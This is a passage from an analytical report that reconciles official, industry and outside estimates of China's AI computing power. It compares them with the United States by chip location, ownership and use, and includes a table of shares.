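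The ministry reported growth of 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which almost exactly matches the increase from 788 to 2,185. That is growth by a factor of about 2.8, slower than the average of 3.3 a year that Stanford HAI gives for the world since 2022, but slightly faster than Epoch's 2.6 for the most recent year. Meeting the 2030 target would require growth of only about 40 percent a year.

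Older official figures don't fit the series. The same ministry put intelligent computing power at 90 EFLOPS at the end of 2024, out of 280 for all computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). An increase from 90 to 788 in six months isn't believable, so the older figure probably used 32-bit speeds. In Epoch's 2021 sample, the average 16-bit speed was 5.6 times the average 32-bit speed. Multiplying 90 by 5.6 gives about 500 EFLOPS, and growth from 500 to 788 in half a year is close to the pace China reported afterwards.

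CAICT publishes its own totals for China and the world. In a white paper translated by CSET, it put China's total computing power at 135 EFLOPS in 2020, up 55 percent in a year. World growth was about 16 percentage points lower, so China's share rose by roughly a ninth. These figures include ordinary servers, and intelligent computing made up just over 40 percent of the Chinese total. The ministry's figures for 2024 put that share at only 32 percent, even though AI grew rapidly in between. CAICT and the ministry therefore probably count different things, and a trend line joining their figures would be wrong.

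The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's capacity in the Top500 and reports that some experts see signs of a "dark pool" of computing power. Much of the 6,000-fold gap comes from measuring speed differently. Eagle's peak 16-bit speed is about 26 times its LINPACK score, so on similar hardware this difference would account for a factor of about 26. The remaining factor of about 230 comes from comparing the whole country's AI capacity with the few machines whose owners submitted them to a voluntary list.

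China's official total for the end of 2025, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, is close to an outside estimate of 1.8 million. ChinaTalk reached that estimate by adding up the chips that Chinese buyers obtained legally from abroad (460,000), those that smugglers brought in (452,000) and those that Chinese companies designed (904,000). The agreement is partly luck, since the estimate for smuggled chips alone could be off by hundreds of thousands either way. The Chinese reports also don't specify whether the official total includes smuggled chips. But it looks unlikely that the total is exaggerated by a factor of five or ten.

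IDC's figures look less reliable by comparison. The firm projected 1,037 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, about a third less than the official figure. If its estimates for earlier years were also too low, Pilz and colleagues found a smaller share of China's clusters than they thought.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip can be in one country, belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. ChinaTalk's estimate includes a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the Chinese company ByteDance and the American company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

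Hawkins and colleagues similarly distinguish between where the chips are, who owns the data centres and who designed the chips. According to Voronoi, American companies designed over 95 percent of the AI chips in their analysis. Their method doesn't count individual chips, so this is presumably a share of cloud locations. A country can therefore host many AI chips and still depend on the United States for data centre ownership and chip design.

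Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to work out where computing power is located. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. But customs records can conflict. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

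China's share is smaller when computing power is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google owned about 25 percent. It estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

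| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, among the 15 countries with the most (Cloudscene) | 2025 | 57% | 5% |
| Co-location data centres (World Bank) | June 2025 | 26% | 11% |
| Power capacity of those centres | June 2025 | 39% | 7% |
| Top500 systems | June 2025 | 35% | 9% |
| Top500 capacity | June 2025 | About 50% | At most 2% |
| Cloud regions offering H100s (TIME) | 2024 | 8 regions | None |
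| Known AI clusters, 16-bit (Pilz and colleagues) | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Location of AI chips (Epoch AI) | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Ownership of AI chips (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Official Chinese total, as a share of about 20 million H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | – | 8% |
| AI chips China can use, including abroad (ChinaTalk) | 2026 | – | 14% |

The American share is lowest, at 26 percent, in the count of co-location centres. That count leaves out the data centres that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft run for themselves, which hold most of their AI chips.

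The American shares by location (72 percent) and by ownership (71 percent) are close only by coincidence. The ownership figure covers just five companies but includes their data centres abroad. Counting other American owners would raise it, since xAI alone had roughly 3 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025.

For China, most of the gap between 5 and 10 percent probably comes from chips that the ownership figure leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, or 3 percent of the world total. Epoch's ownership data also leave out chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei, which ChinaTalk puts at about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 percent. Adding both to the 5 percent gives about 9 percent.

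The 15 percent figure in the cluster data is higher partly because it is older. The world's stock of AI chips roughly doubled between March and December 2025, and American companies bought most of the new chips.

China's share rises to 14 percent when it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to their owners, not to the companies that rent them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It doubts that they can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, since nearly all the communication in a training run is inside the data centre.

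A better estimate would need information from the companies that rent out the chips. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers how much of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none gave a figure.
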